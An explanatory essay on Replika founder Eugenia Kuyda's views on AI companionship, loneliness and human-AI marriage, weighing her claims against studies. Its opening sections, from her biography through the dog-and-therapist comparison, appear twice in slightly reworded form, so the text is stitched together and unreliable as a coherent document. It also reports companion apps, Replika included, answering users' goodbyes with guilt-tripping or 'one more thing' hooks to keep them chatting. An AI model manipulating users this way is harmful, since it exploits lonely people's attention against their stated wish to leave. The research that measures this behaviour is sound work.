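# Eugenia Kuyda's public views on AI companionship, loneliness and human-AI marriage

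## Who Eugenia Kuyda is and what she means by an AI companion

Eugenia Kuyda is a Moscow-born entrepreneur and former journalist who founded Replika, one of the first widely used AI companion apps. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for a personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or partner, rather than for tasks. Kuyda launched Replika in 2017 through her company, Luka, and ran it until early 2025. In talks and interviews she has argued that companions can ease loneliness, that marrying one can be acceptable, and that the industry should set its own standards. These views depend on her idea of what a companion is, which is easier to understand once you know how she came to build one.

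### From a banking chatbot to Replika

Kuyda grew up on the outskirts of Moscow and, by her own account, was lonely for most of her youth. In *Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2020 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, she described her first career as undercover reporting, in which she would take a job in a restaurant or a strip club and write about it. She later attended London Business School, according to MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). Back in Russia, she worked for a telecoms businessman who wanted to build a bank on top of a mobile network. Few of the intended customers had smartphones, so the bank needed a chatbot that worked by text message.

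Kuyda programmed the prototype herself as a handful of if-this-then-that rules and took it around poor factory towns to see how people got on with it. One woman, who worked in a glass factory, began to cry during the interview and said that nobody else really cared for her that much.

Kuyda still tells this story, and she drew a specific lesson from it: in 2012 the technology wasn't ready, but people were. If a few rules could move someone to tears, then most of the force came from the woman's need and very little from the software. Kuyda's way of putting this is that the product would be about "human vulnerabilities" more than technical capabilities. (A critic could use exactly the same phrase. A need that strong is also easy to exploit.)

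The company she then started went years without a real product. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, built a bot that recommended restaurants, and tried 40 or 50 others that almost nobody used. At one point she had the staff rate their own daily conversations from 1, meaning they would pay to avoid it, to 10, meaning they would pay to have it. Errands such as cancelling a cable subscription or moving a restaurant booking scored 1, she recalled in *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, an early 2023 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Talks with friends, therapists, coaches or a stranger on a plane scored 10. The staff also noticed that they had done most of the talking in many of the best conversations, which suggested that it might be feasible to build a chatbot that listened, even though nobody could yet build one that talked well.

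On 28 November 2015, a speeding car hit Kuyda's closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, on a pedestrian crossing in Moscow. He died the same day. They had been sharing a flat in San Francisco, and a couple of months earlier Mazurenko had recorded a pitch to Y Combinator for a startup about death, which included AI avatars that would store the memory of a person. Kuyda found the video on her computer and decided to make something similar for him.

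Kuyda explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the bot was technically simple. She gathered about 10,000 messages from her own conversations with him and from those that friends sent her. A retrieval model, which selects existing text and doesn't write any, ranked these messages as possible replies to what the user typed, and a few scripts ran on top of it. Kuyda said that the bot made "tons of mistakes" and still felt like him. She also said that it could not think as he had. Software could copy his tone and phrases, she said, but she saw nothing on the horizon that would produce his opinion on something that happened after his death.

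After the journalist Casey Newton wrote about the memorial bot for The Verge, people who had never met Mazurenko began to confide in it, although Kuyda described it as "barely making any sense". Her team took these conversations as evidence of demand and built a prototype of an AI friend for anyone who wanted one.

### What a Replika user does, and how many there are

A new user downloads the app, chooses how the companion looks, names it and picks a kind of relationship. Friendship and romance are the popular choices. After that, the user and companion mostly talk, by text or voice. The user can also place the companion's 3D figure in their living room through the phone's camera, or do activities with it, such as writing a song. The app also writes a diary from the companion's point of view, which the user can read on returning. Paying subscribers get extras, including larger language models.

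The technology has changed more than the routine. Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution that in the early years, scripts and retrieval supplied about 90% of the conversation. By 2023, generative models, which compose new text, supplied about 90%. She said the change had made the product much harder to control, since her staff could read scripts before users saw them but can't do that with generated replies.

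Replika had over 30 million users by the company's own count, which MindSite News published in February 2026. Newton's interview with Kuyda for Platformer, *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, put the company's claim at more than 40 million. These totals count sign-ups, so they include people who tried the app briefly years ago. *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2024) reported 2 million users and 500,000 paying subscribers as of June 2024. The smaller figures are the relevant ones for questions about how companions affect people.

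Kuyda said in 2023 that the largest group of users was aged 18 to 25. She also described users who were widowers, carers, people with disabilities, married people who felt they had to be strong all the time, and gay people who could not come out where they lived. In 2020 she had said that the most active users tended to live in small towns and own old Android phones.

### A dog, a therapist, or neither

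Kuyda's central claim is that companions are a separate kind of relationship. In Decoder's *Replika CEO Eugenia Kuyda says it’s okay if we end up marrying* (2024), she compared a Replika to a dog and to a therapist. People have both without thinking that either has replaced their friends. In her terms, a companion should be a complement to human relationships, not a substitute for them.

Nilay Patel, who hosts the podcast, objected to the comparisons because a dog has a will of its own and a therapist can end the relationship, while a Replika has no life apart from the user, who can't lose it by behaving badly.

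Kuyda holds that a companion is its own kind of thing, so her position can stand even if both comparisons fail in places. The objection is about whether something that can't refuse you can be in a relationship at all, so it doesn't really depend on the comparisons either. Her other interviews are more informative on this question. In 2020 Lex Fridman asked her whether a Replika should be able to leave its user for somebody else, as the AI does in the film *Her*. She answered that the company judged every feature only by whether it improved people's emotional outcomes. By that test, a companion could leave, but only if leaving would be good for the user. That is a design decision made on the user's behalf, and I doubt Patel would count it as agency.

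## Who Eugenia Kuyda is and what she means by an AI companion

Eugenia Kuyda is a Moscow-born entrepreneur and former journalist who founded Replika, one of the first widely used AI companion apps. An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses mainly for a personal relationship, as a friend, confidant or partner, rather than for tasks. Kuyda launched Replika in 2017 through her company, Luka, and ran it until early 2025. In talks and interviews she has argued that companions can ease loneliness, that marrying one can be acceptable, and that the industry should set its own standards. These views depend on her idea of what a companion is, which is easier to understand in light of how she came to build one.

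### From a banking chatbot to Replika

Kuyda grew up on the outskirts of Moscow and, by her own account, was lonely for much of her youth. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Eugenia Kuyda*, a 2020 interview, she described her first career as undercover reporting, in which she would take a job in a restaurant or a strip club and write about it. She later attended London Business School, according to MindSite News' *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One* (2026). Back in Russia, she worked for a telecoms businessman who wanted to build a bank on top of a mobile network. Few of the intended customers had smartphones, so the bank would have to work by text message, which required a chatbot.

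Kuyda programmed the prototype herself, using a few if-this-then-that rules, and took it to poor factory towns to see how people responded to it. One woman, who worked in a glass factory, began to cry during the interview and said that nobody else really cared for her that much.

Kuyda drew a specific lesson from this: in 2012 the technology wasn't ready, but people were. If a few rules could move someone to tears, then most of the force came from the woman's need and very little from the software. Kuyda's way of putting it is that the product would be about "human vulnerabilities" more than technical capabilities. (A critic could use exactly the same phrase. A need that strong is also easy to exploit.)

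The company she then started went years without a real product. It went through the startup accelerator Y Combinator, built a bot that recommended restaurants, and tried 40 or 50 others that almost nobody used. At one point she had the staff rate their daily conversations from 1 (they would pay to avoid it) to 10 (they would pay to have it). Errands, such as cancelling a cable subscription or moving a restaurant booking, scored 1, as she recalled in The Cognitive Revolution's *Creating Compassionate AI with Replika's Eugenia Kuyda*, a podcast from early 2023. Conversations with friends, therapists, coaches or a stranger on a plane scored 10. The staff also noticed that they had done most of the talking in many of the best conversations. This suggested that a chatbot that listened might be within reach, even though nobody could yet build one that talked well.

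On 28 November 2015, a speeding car hit Kuyda's closest friend, Roman Mazurenko, on a pedestrian crossing in Moscow. He died the same day. The two had been sharing a flat in San Francisco, and a couple of months earlier Mazurenko had recorded a pitch to Y Combinator for a startup about death, with plans that included AI avatars that would store the memory of a person. Kuyda found the video on her computer and decided to make something similar for him.

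Kuyda explained on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the bot was technically simple. She gathered about 10,000 messages from her own conversations with him and from friends. A retrieval model, which selects existing text rather than writing it, ranked these messages as possible replies to whatever the user typed. A few scripts supplemented the model. Kuyda said the bot made "tons of mistakes" but still felt like him. She said software could copy his tone and phrases but not think as he had, and she saw nothing coming in the next year or two that would produce his opinion on present-day problems.

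After the journalist Casey Newton wrote about the memorial bot for The Verge, people who had never met Mazurenko began to confide in it, although Kuyda said it was "barely making any sense". Her team took these conversations as evidence of demand and built a prototype of an AI friend for anyone who wanted one.

### What a Replika user does, and how many there are

A new user downloads the app, chooses how the companion looks, gives it a name and picks a kind of relationship, such as friendship or romance. After that, the two mostly talk, by text or voice. The user can also use the phone's camera to see the companion's 3D figure in their living room. The two can do activities together, such as writing a song, and the software produces a diary, written from the companion's point of view, that the user can read on returning. The basic app is free, and subscribers pay for extras.

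The technology behind Replika has changed more than the routine of using it. In the early years, Kuyda told The Cognitive Revolution, scripts and retrieval supplied about 90% of the product. By 2023, generative models, which compose new text, supplied about 90%. She said this change had made the product much harder to control, since her staff could read scripts before any user saw them but can't do the same with generated replies.

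Replika had over 30 million users by the company's own count, which MindSite News published in February 2026. Newton, who interviewed Kuyda again in 2026 for Platformer's *This founder isn’t hiring junior engineers anymore*, put the claimed total at more than 40 million. These totals count sign-ups, so they include people who tried the app only briefly. Hinchliffe and Abrams (2024), in *AI chatbots are stereotyped as for lonely men*, gave much smaller figures of 2 million users and 500,000 paying subscribers as of June 2024. The smaller figures are more useful for questions about how companions affect people over time.

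Kuyda said in 2023 that the largest group of users was aged 18 to 25. She also described widowers, carers, people with disabilities, married people who felt they had to be strong all the time, and gay people who could not come out where they lived. In 2020 she had said that most of the keenest users lived in small towns and didn't earn much.

### A dog, a therapist, or neither

Kuyda's central claim about AI companions is that they are a separate kind of relationship. In Decoder's *Replika CEO Eugenia Kuyda says it’s okay if we end up marrying* (2024), she compared a Replika to a dog and to a therapist, both of which people can have without thinking that either has replaced their friends. In her terms, a companion should be a complement to human relationships, not a substitute for them.

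Nilay Patel, who hosts the podcast, objected that a chatbot, unlike a dog, has no will of its own and, unlike a therapist, can't end the relationship.

Kuyda considers a companion its own kind of thing, so her position doesn't require either comparison to hold in every respect. Patel's point doesn't depend on the comparisons either. It concerns whether something that can't refuse you can be a party to a relationship at all, and her other interviews address that more directly. In 2020 Lex Fridman asked her whether a Replika should be able to leave its user for somebody else, as the AI does in the film *Her*. She answered that the company judged every feature only by whether it improved people's emotional outcomes. By that standard, a companion could leave only if that would be good for the user, which would make its leaving a design decision rather than an exercise of its own will.

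Replika has a mild limit on use. After about 50 messages in a day, the companion "gets tired" and the user stops earning points, but the companion doesn't refuse to continue the conversation. Kuyda presented this in 2023 as a nudge to take a break.

Kuyda gave a more interesting answer almost in passing, when she spoke to Platformer. She said that many human relationships already depend mostly on what one side puts into them. People talk to God, for example, who may not respond. She had also been on dates where she half-listened while thinking about groceries, and the man told her it was the best conversation he'd ever had. If she is right, the other side's agency matters less to the experience than Patel assumes. But this is a defense of the experience, not of the relationship. The man on the date misunderstood what was happening, and most people would want to know if they were in his position.

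Kuyda herself raised the worry early on that AI companions could replace human relationships. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, she imagined a perfect AI friend who knows you better than any human does, and asked, "Why would you choose another human?" She called this perhaps her main source of anxiety and acknowledged that such a friend might leave people more disconnected whatever the company did. In 2023 she said the aim was a product that improves a user's life and doesn't "cannibalize" their relationships, and that achieving this meant measuring happiness over the long run, a precursor to the flourishing metric she later proposed. That July, as Fortune (2023) reported, she conceded onstage that relying on a chatbot to the exclusion of people could make loneliness worse.

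Kuyda also used the therapist comparison in the 2020 interview, where she explained users falling in love with their Replikas as transference, the process by which patients fall for their therapists. The dog comparison seems to have come later. In 2023, asked whether Replika was a painkiller or a vitamin (investors' slang for products people need and products that are nice to have), she said that nobody would compare a husband, a wife or a best friend to a pill, and that a companion done right could matter on that scale. This is hard to reconcile with the dog comparison, because a companion as important as a spouse could clearly crowd out a marriage, which nobody worries about with a dog.

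The word "complement" also doesn't suit some of the users she describes. A widower who sees nobody for days has few relationships for a companion to add to. His choice may be between a Replika and nothing, and we can't tell from her definition whether a Replika would help him back towards other people or make it easier to do without them.

### What she takes from Carl Rogers

Kuyda's idea of how a companion should treat its user comes largely from Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy. She has called his *On Becoming a Person* probably the most important book for Replika. She found out only afterwards that ELIZA, the early chatbot Joseph Weizenbaum built at MIT, was a parody of a Rogerian therapist.

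In her telling, therapists before Rogers looked for what was broken in people, while Rogers assumed that everyone is inclined to grow and that the right relationship lets them. She takes from him unconditional positive regard (his term for accepting a client without conditions), a belief in the person's capacity for growth, and a willingness to let them be a separate person. In 2020 she also listed deep understanding and being as genuine as possible.

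The core conditions Rogers set out in a 1957 paper overlap only partly with this. He asked therapists for three things: unconditional positive regard, empathic understanding, and congruence, or genuineness, meaning that what therapists show matches what they feel. Growth and separateness also matter in his work, but he treated growth as an assumption about clients and separateness as one mark of a good helping relationship. Kuyda's longer list covers all three core conditions. The shorter list of regard, growth and separateness leaves out empathic understanding and congruence, which software has the most trouble supplying.

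Acceptance is easier to build than genuineness, since a program doesn't lose patience. Kuyda told Fridman that the first Replikas were relentlessly cheerful and felt shallow, so the team scripted conversations in which the companion opened up, admitted to struggles and asked the user for help. By Rogers's standard, a scripted confession is a front. Kuyda openly described the appearance of self-awareness as "a bunch of tricks" and thought that simulating it was enough if people felt better. She also said that Rogers's book mentions that machines might do this kind of work. They may be able to, but the case for them then rests on measured results, because Rogers's authority doesn't extend to a relationship that lacks genuineness, one of his conditions.

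### Her position now

Kuyda stepped down as Replika's chief executive in early 2025. Dmytro Klochko succeeded her, and Replika's *Press & Research* page lists him as chief executive. The change got little notice at first. On 10 October 2025, Netmart Updates' *Replika CEO Eugenia Kuyda Launches Wabi for Ethical AI Daily Apps* (2025) summarised a Business Insider report about it. Kuyda now runs Wabi, a company that lets people make their own small apps. EconoTimes' *Replika Founder Opens Wabi's AI Assistant for Group Chats* reports that she was still launching products there in October 2026.

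Kuyda remains an adviser to Replika and is reportedly its largest shareholder. The company raised about $11 million in its early years and, she said in 2023, had supported itself from its own profits since. So she probably still has a large financial stake in Replika when she argues that companions are good for people or that the industry can write its own rules. That doesn't make her wrong, and she has volunteered more doubts about her own product than most founders do, but it is a reason to prefer evidence from people without a stake where it exists.

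Her main statements, with her role at the time:

- **2020:** Lex Fridman Podcast, as chief executive of Replika
- **Early 2023:** The Cognitive Revolution, two conversations about a week apart, as chief executive
- **July 2023:** remarks onstage at a conference, in Fortune, as chief executive
- **12 August 2024:** Decoder, as chief executive
- **January 2025:** publication of her TED talk, close to the time she stepped down
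- **October 2025:** interview with MindSite News, published in February 2026, as adviser to Replika and founder of Wabi
- **2026:** Platformer, as founder of Wabi

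## The TED talk: whether AI companions can ease loneliness

In her short TED talk *Can AI companions help heal loneliness?*, Kuyda (2025) argued that AI companions could relieve loneliness or make it far worse, depending on what their makers build them to do. Simpol's *The promise, peril of AI companionship* quotes the talk at length.

### The argument, step by step

Kuyda starts by saying that loneliness is "through the roof" and raises the risk of an early death by half. She says phones and social media made people this lonely before AI companions existed, a point she repeated to MindSite News. She has the order of events right. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* cites a University of Rochester study in which the average American's time alone rose from 4.75 hours a day in 2003 to 5.5 in 2020, while time with friends fell from an hour to 20 minutes. Time alone isn't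 the same as loneliness, and 2020 was a pandemic year, so these figures may overstate the trend. The timing also shows only that companions didn't start the problem, and they could still add to it.

Kuyda then says that AI companions have already helped people. A man who had lost his wife of 40 years began meeting people again and even dating. A woman found the strength to leave an abusive relationship, a student with social anxiety gained confidence, and a woman caring for her paralysed husband found comfort. Kuyda cites two studies in support, one from Stanford and one from Harvard.

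Kuyda then asks whether AI companions are potentially "the most dangerous tech that humans ever created", "if not done right". She has in mind the perfect AI friend she was already worried about in 2020, whose company people might prefer to each other's, rather than rogue machines. Everyone might stay healthy and productive, she says, and "slowly die inside".

She considers giving up the technology unrealistic, saying, "We're way past that point." She thinks the only solution is to build something even more powerful that brings people back together. Her ideal companion would notice her reading Twitter first thing in the morning and nudge her to go outside. It would remind her of a friend she hadn't contacted in weeks, or help her settle an argument with her partner.

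The argument is weakest where it moves from "we can't disconnect" to "the only solution". There are many options between giving up phones and building something more attractive than phones, such as making social media less compulsive or limiting what companions do.

Her remedy also doesn't quite fit the danger. She warns that people could withdraw because the companion is such good company, and a firm with no interest in screen time could still build one like that. A patient companion that is always awake is easier to be with than a tired spouse, even if it is designed for the user's benefit. So her companion would have to be attractive enough to compete with Twitter and then use that influence to send people elsewhere. Good therapists do something like this, but whether a product can do it for millions of people has to be measured.

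### What a flourishing metric would reward

Kuyda mainly proposes to stop optimising for engagement, meaning how much and how often people use a product. She says in the talk that relationships that keep us addicted are almost always unhealthy, yet people praise companion companies for high engagement numbers. In *Replika is building your next friend*, a Masters of Scale interview from late 2024, she set out her alternative, a "human flourishing metric" that would cover meaning and purpose, close relationships, mental and physical health, and financial stability.

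She separates this from happiness, which Replika had mostly aimed at before. Someone whose friend has just died will be unhappy, but their life as a whole may still be going well. A companion designed to pursue only happiness might distract them from their grief. She also doesn't want to maximise social contact. She says that it is sometimes good to be alone, and that a companion should sometimes tell you to drop a friend who keeps pushing you down.

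For example, a user might open the app at bedtime, when Kuyda says people tend to have their longest session, and mention a friend she hasn't spoken to for two months. The companion could ask about the friendship and keep her talking for an hour, or it could suggest that she close the app and write to the friend, which would end the session after five minutes.

- **Engagement** rewards the first reply, 60 minutes to five. A system that learns from this score will learn to keep her talking.
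- **Happiness that evening** may well reward the first reply too, because a warm chat is pleasant and writing to a neglected friend is awkward.
- **Flourishing** rewards whichever reply leaves her better off months later. If the friends start meeting again, that is the second. If the friend never answers, it may not be.

The example also shows why companies prefer to measure engagement, which they can do the same night for every conversation. Measuring flourishing takes months and a questionnaire, and by then a new job or an illness may have changed the user's answers more than the companion did. A company would need faster substitutes, such as whether the user contacted anyone that week, and would have to check that these predict a better life.

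Her point about dropping a bad friend is even harder to assess. An engagement-driven companion might give the same advice, since a user with fewer friends has more time for the app. You couldn't tell the two companions apart from the conversation alone; you would need to know what happened to their users.

Replika doesn't appear to have published a flourishing metric or any results from one. In the Masters of Scale interview, Kuyda described the metric as something to create. By August 2025 she was presenting flourishing, rather than retention, as Replika's goal, according to TBPN Digest's *Replika's Eugenia Kuyda on the GPT-4o deprecation backlash* (2025). Without published results, nobody outside the company can check whether Replika is meeting that goal.

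Kuyda takes the idea of flourishing from research at Harvard. She defines it as a state in which all aspects of life are good, which is close to the definition that Harvard's Human Flourishing Program uses. Despite this similar goal, the program wants developers to stop building relational chatbots because it predicts, but has not shown, that they will damage human relationships in the long run.

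### How companies would make money

Kuyda knows that a company won't keep to a metric if its business model works against it. She told Masters of Scale that users should pay, so that they are not the product, and that for now this means subscriptions. Once the AI is good enough, she would like to move to sliding-scale donations based on how much users judge the companion has helped them. She also wants to push companies to state, when someone downloads a companion, what its main goal is and how it makes money. According to TBPN Digest, she went further in the August 2025 interview and called for a ban on advertising as a business model for companions.

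Subscriptions remove the incentive to sell a lonely person's attention to advertisers, but the company still has an incentive to keep that person lonely. If the widower in her talk meets someone and stops needing Replika, he counts as a success by the flourishing metric, but the company loses his subscription. Donations would be better here because he could pay when he left. But users would probably judge by how they felt at the time, and the most dependent might give the most. Any company can write "flourishing" on its download page, so stating that goal would mean little unless the company also had to publish results.

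### The Stanford survey and the "3 percent"

In the talk, Kuyda says that "Nature published our first study with Stanford", and that the study showed Replika improving emotional wellbeing and curbing suicidal ideation "in 3 percent of cases". *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *npj Mental Health Research*, a separate journal from the publisher of *Nature*.

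The researchers surveyed 1,006 adult students in late 2021, all of whom had used Replika for more than a month. They emailed people from a list of app users and gave each respondent a $20 gift card. The study had no comparison group of non-users and no measurements from before the students started using Replika. A Stanford seed grant paid for the work, according to *Author Correction* (Maples, Cerit and colleagues, 2024).

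The "3 percent of cases" figure is the share of all survey respondents, 30 people, who wrote without being asked that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. It isn't a success rate among people with suicidal thoughts, which can't be calculated because the paper doesn't report how many respondents had been suicidal. The true number could be higher, since nobody asked respondents about this directly. But a survey of people who had stayed for at least a month would tend to miss anyone who felt worse and left.

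Thirty people saying that a chatbot kept them alive still justifies a proper trial. Maples and colleagues say that their positive findings need further study because of selection bias. They studied an older version of Replika, which combined generated text with scripts by clinical psychologists and referred users to crisis lines when they typed certain keywords. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of the evidence, cites the 3% alongside another study in which none of 29 commercially available chatbots gave an adequate response to a crisis. Kuyda told Masters of Scale that Replika refers suicidal users to hotlines and is "not equipped to solve this".

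The survey is more useful on whether companions replace people. About 23% of the other respondents said that Replika had stimulated their human relationships, and 8% said it had displaced them. That favours Kuyda, but 69% reported neither effect, and people can misjudge how an app has affected their friendships.

### The Harvard experiments

Kuyda also says in the talk that a Harvard study showed "how Replika helps reduce loneliness". *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) used the researchers' own chatbot, Jessie, in its experiments, not Replika. Jessie ran on OpenAI's models. The researchers decided to test the idea after Kuyda and her investors told them that Replika made people less lonely. Harvard Business School provided part of the funding. The paper does cover Replika in an analysis of app reviews. Of the 14,440 Replika reviews, 19.5% mentioned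 loneliness, usually favourably, but reviews can't show that the app made people less lonely.

In October 2025 Kuyda described the two papers as one study, probably by mistake. She told MindSite News that a study "we did with Harvard", published in *Nature*, had shown reductions in both loneliness and suicidal thoughts. No study matches that description, and the suicide finding comes from Stanford.

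The Harvard experiments are much stronger evidence than the survey because the researchers assigned people to conditions at random. In one, participants spent 15 minutes talking to a chatbot called Jessie, chatting with another person, watching YouTube or doing nothing. On a 100-point scale, loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 with the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 with the person. It didn't change significantly with YouTube, and it rose among those who did nothing. This is limited evidence that a chatbot works as well as a human, though, because the human was a stranger from the same online work site, chatting by text, and only 32 to 58 people remained in each group after exclusions.

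Another experiment compared three chatbots that ran on the same model with different instructions. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 with a businesslike assistant, but didn't fall with a bot that could only do simple tasks such as arithmetic. Feeling heard explained much of the difference, which is good support for Kuyda's emphasis on acceptance, an idea she takes from Carl Rogers.

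The most informative experiment lasted a week. The 314 people who completed the chatbot condition talked to Jessie for 15 minutes a day, and 362 others only filled in a daily questionnaire. Loneliness fell by about six points during the average chatbot session. It also fell gradually over the week in both groups, so the chatbot probably didn't cause that decline. Each new session brought another drop of similar size, so most of the previous day's relief must have worn off by then.

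So the chatbot reliably made people feel better for a while, but there was no sign that it treated the cause of their loneliness. The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), accordingly describes "momentary reductions". Temporary relief is a real benefit to someone who is miserable, but it is much less than Kuyda promises in the talk.

### Trials and surveys over longer periods

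*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) tested Replika itself for longer, assigning people either to chat with it every day for 21 days or to play word games. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships among the 183 participants.

This trial is the closest thing to a direct test of Kuyda's claim, and it found neither the benefit she hopes for nor the harm she fears. But a trial of this size could miss a small effect. The researchers also asked participants, for privacy reasons, not to tell Replika anything sensitive, which may have ruled out some of the conversations that help most. Using an assigned app for three weeks may also be quite different from spending years with a companion you sought out.

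A larger trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), followed 981 people for four weeks. Some had a personal topic to discuss with the chatbot each day, to imitate companion use. The heaviest daily users ended up lonelier and more dependent, according to Cave's *Do AI companions help with loneliness?*, a company's summary of the research. This doesn't prove that heavy use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to talk and lonelier people may have talked more.

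Evidence over a full year is less favourable to companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a rival service, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship predicted less interaction with other people and, through that, lower wellbeing. Kuyda warned about this mechanism in the talk, but the chatbots in the study were far short of the perfect companion she imagined. Again, nobody assigned these people to use a companion, so some may already have been drifting away from others. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also didn't return, and statistical methods could only partly correct for that loss.

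*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports that people become less lonely and interact more with others when they give up AI. If that is right, it casts some doubt on Kuyda's claim that disconnecting is no longer an option.

### How Replika responds to a goodbye

How a companion responds when a user tries to leave is a good test of what its design rewards. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) tested six apps this way. They had a language model play the user, exchange four messages with the companion and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, for example by making the user feel guilty, hinting that the user would miss something or ignoring the goodbye.

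Replika's replies were manipulative in 62 of 200 cases, or 31%. The average across the five mainstream apps was 37.4%.

The researchers then tried such replies on 1,161 people who had just spent 15 minutes with a chatbot. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds after a polite goodbye, and 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they went. Curiosity or anger, depending on the message, explained why people stayed, but enjoyment didn't. In a sample of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of the users repeated that they wanted to leave.

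These results illustrate Kuyda's case against engagement well, because usage rose while users were annoyed or trying to leave. But her own app, Replika, is one of the examples. The researchers collected the replies before late May 2025, so they describe the app at roughly the time she handed it over. The replies don't show what anyone intended, since a model can pick up clinginess from human conversation without a company asking for it. Replika also doesn't always behave this way. When Rana el Kaliouby, who interviewed Kuyda for Masters of Scale, mentioned a dinner to her own Replika, it told her to go and get ready. Still, a company serious about measuring flourishing could test 200 goodbyes in an afternoon and fix any problems it found.

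The results also complicate Kuyda's view that advertising is the main thing to ban. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried ads, had the highest rates of manipulative replies, at 59% and 57%. But Chai also carried ads, and its rate was 13.5%, less than half that of Replika, which had no ads. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time. It produced no manipulative replies in 200 goodbyes.

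## The Decoder interview: romance and marriage with an AI

Some users stay with their Replika and call it a marriage, unlike the widower in Kuyda's TED talk, who went back to dating. In August 2024, Nilay Patel asked her on Decoder whether that was all right. She said it was, "as long as it's making you happier in the long run". By happier she meant better emotional wellbeing, less loneliness and a stronger sense of connection to other people.

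Kuyda was talking about marriage as users practise it, which usually means exchanging vows with a chatbot and sometimes wearing a ring. These marriages have no legal force, and she doesn't appear to have called for legal recognition in any interview.

Kuyda regards romance as one "flavor" of companionship among several. She says most users know the companion isn't a real being, and she describes the technology as "just a model". Her position is coherent, since people cry over novels without believing the characters are real, and an adult can take comfort in a pretend marriage while knowing it is pretend.

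But knowing this may protect users less than she suggests. In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) asked companion app users to imagine an update that let their companion talk to thousands more users and be in love with over 600 of them. Their expected mourning averaged 40 on a 100-point scale, compared with 14 among people who imagined no change, even though the systems they used already talked to thousands of people at once.

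### Happier for how long, and compared with what?

Kuyda's condition doesn't specify who decides whether it has been met. Presumably the user does, but Kuyda said in 2023 that Replika also monitored whether users reported being happier or less lonely after talking to the chatbot (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). That measures short-term effects. Most of the relief in the week-long Harvard experiment wore off between sessions, so a user could report feeling better every evening for a year and be no better off at the end.

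The comparison is harder still. Suppose a man rates his life at 4 out of 10 after a divorce, marries his Replika and rates it at 7 for the next five years. He passes Kuyda's test. But if he would otherwise have been miserable for one year and then met someone who made his life an 8, the Replika has kept him from a better life. Neither he nor the company can know what would have happened without it. A trial could estimate the average effect by comparing groups, but few people would let a researcher decide whether they start a romantic relationship with a chatbot.

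Kuyda's condition for marrying an AI is stricter than the one most societies set for marrying a person, since human couples don't have to prove that marriage will make them happier. Someone who thinks people should run their own lives might reasonably drop that condition.

It also differs slightly from the flourishing standard she proposed later that year. Flourishing includes close relationships, so the company would have to decide whether an AI spouse counts as one. If it does, a user who has stopped seeing everyone else could still score well. If it doesn't, some contented users would fail, and Kuyda would have to tell them that their happiness wasn't enough. Her mention of connection to other people suggests she leans towards not counting an AI spouse.

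### The stepping stone

Patel objected that a spouse is hardly a complement to human relationships. Kuyda answered with the story of a user who had a romantic relationship with his Replika after a hard divorce. He then met a girlfriend, and the Replika went back to being a friend he sometimes confided in. For many people, she said, the companion is a stepping stone to a human partner.

The story shows that this can happen, but not that the Replika caused it, since many divorced people eventually meet someone anyway. It is also an answer to Patel only for people who move on, and a user who calls the relationship a marriage is probably less likely to see it as a phase. New York Magazine's *The Man of Your Dreams* quotes a woman in her fifties who valued being able to "experience emotions without having to be in the actual situation". That might prepare someone for a relationship or give them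 a reason never to have one.

The research is inconclusive. *Digital Companionship* (2025), which studied users of Replika and another chatbot, describes gains in confidence with other people, but about a third of users also reported negative consequences. PsyPost's *Are AI lovers replacing real romantic partners?* covers a study suggesting that fulfilment in a virtual relationship might weaken the motive to look for a partner, but that a well-designed virtual relationship might encourage healthy attitudes to marriage. The 21-day Replika trial found no overall effect on human relationships, though it wasn't designed to test romances.

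Replika could easily investigate part of this, because users choose their companion's status themselves. The company could ask everyone who changes "spouse" or "partner" back to "friend" what happened. It would also need to follow those who never change it, since they are the people Patel was asking about.

Some users have both a human and an AI partner. *My Boyfriend is AI* (Pataranutaporn, Karny and colleagues, 2025), an analysis of a Reddit community, found that some users' human partners supported the AI relationship. Such support may be unusual. An opinion piece in the Miami Herald cites a Kinsey Institute finding that 60% of single people consider AI relationships cheating. It also describes a spouse's involvement with an AI as a growing reason for divorce.

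### Habits learned from an obedient partner

Patel also worried that someone who spends years with a partner that goes along with everything might come to expect the same from people. Kuyda thought this unlikely. She pointed to research and to video games, where players do things they don't go on to do in real life. Patel asked whether she knew this or only hoped it.

The comparison with games gives her argument some support, because decades of research have not established that violent games cause serious violence, although researchers still argue about smaller effects on aggression. But findings about shooting games are weak evidence about Replika. Its users practise conversation, affection and handling disagreement in much the same words they would use with a human partner, while people playing shooting games aren't practising anything they would do in an argument at home.

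A bigger problem for Kuyda is that her best examples depend on users carrying habits from chatbots into human relationships. She told Hinchliffe and Abrams about a woman who left an abusive relationship after experiencing a "healthy" one with a chatbot. The idea of a companion as a stepping stone also depends on this, because the confidence users gain with it has to last when they deal with people. If users can learn from a Replika that they deserve kindness, they can presumably also learn that a partner never needs anything from them. The studies she cites on loneliness and suicidal thoughts didn't measure which lesson is more common.

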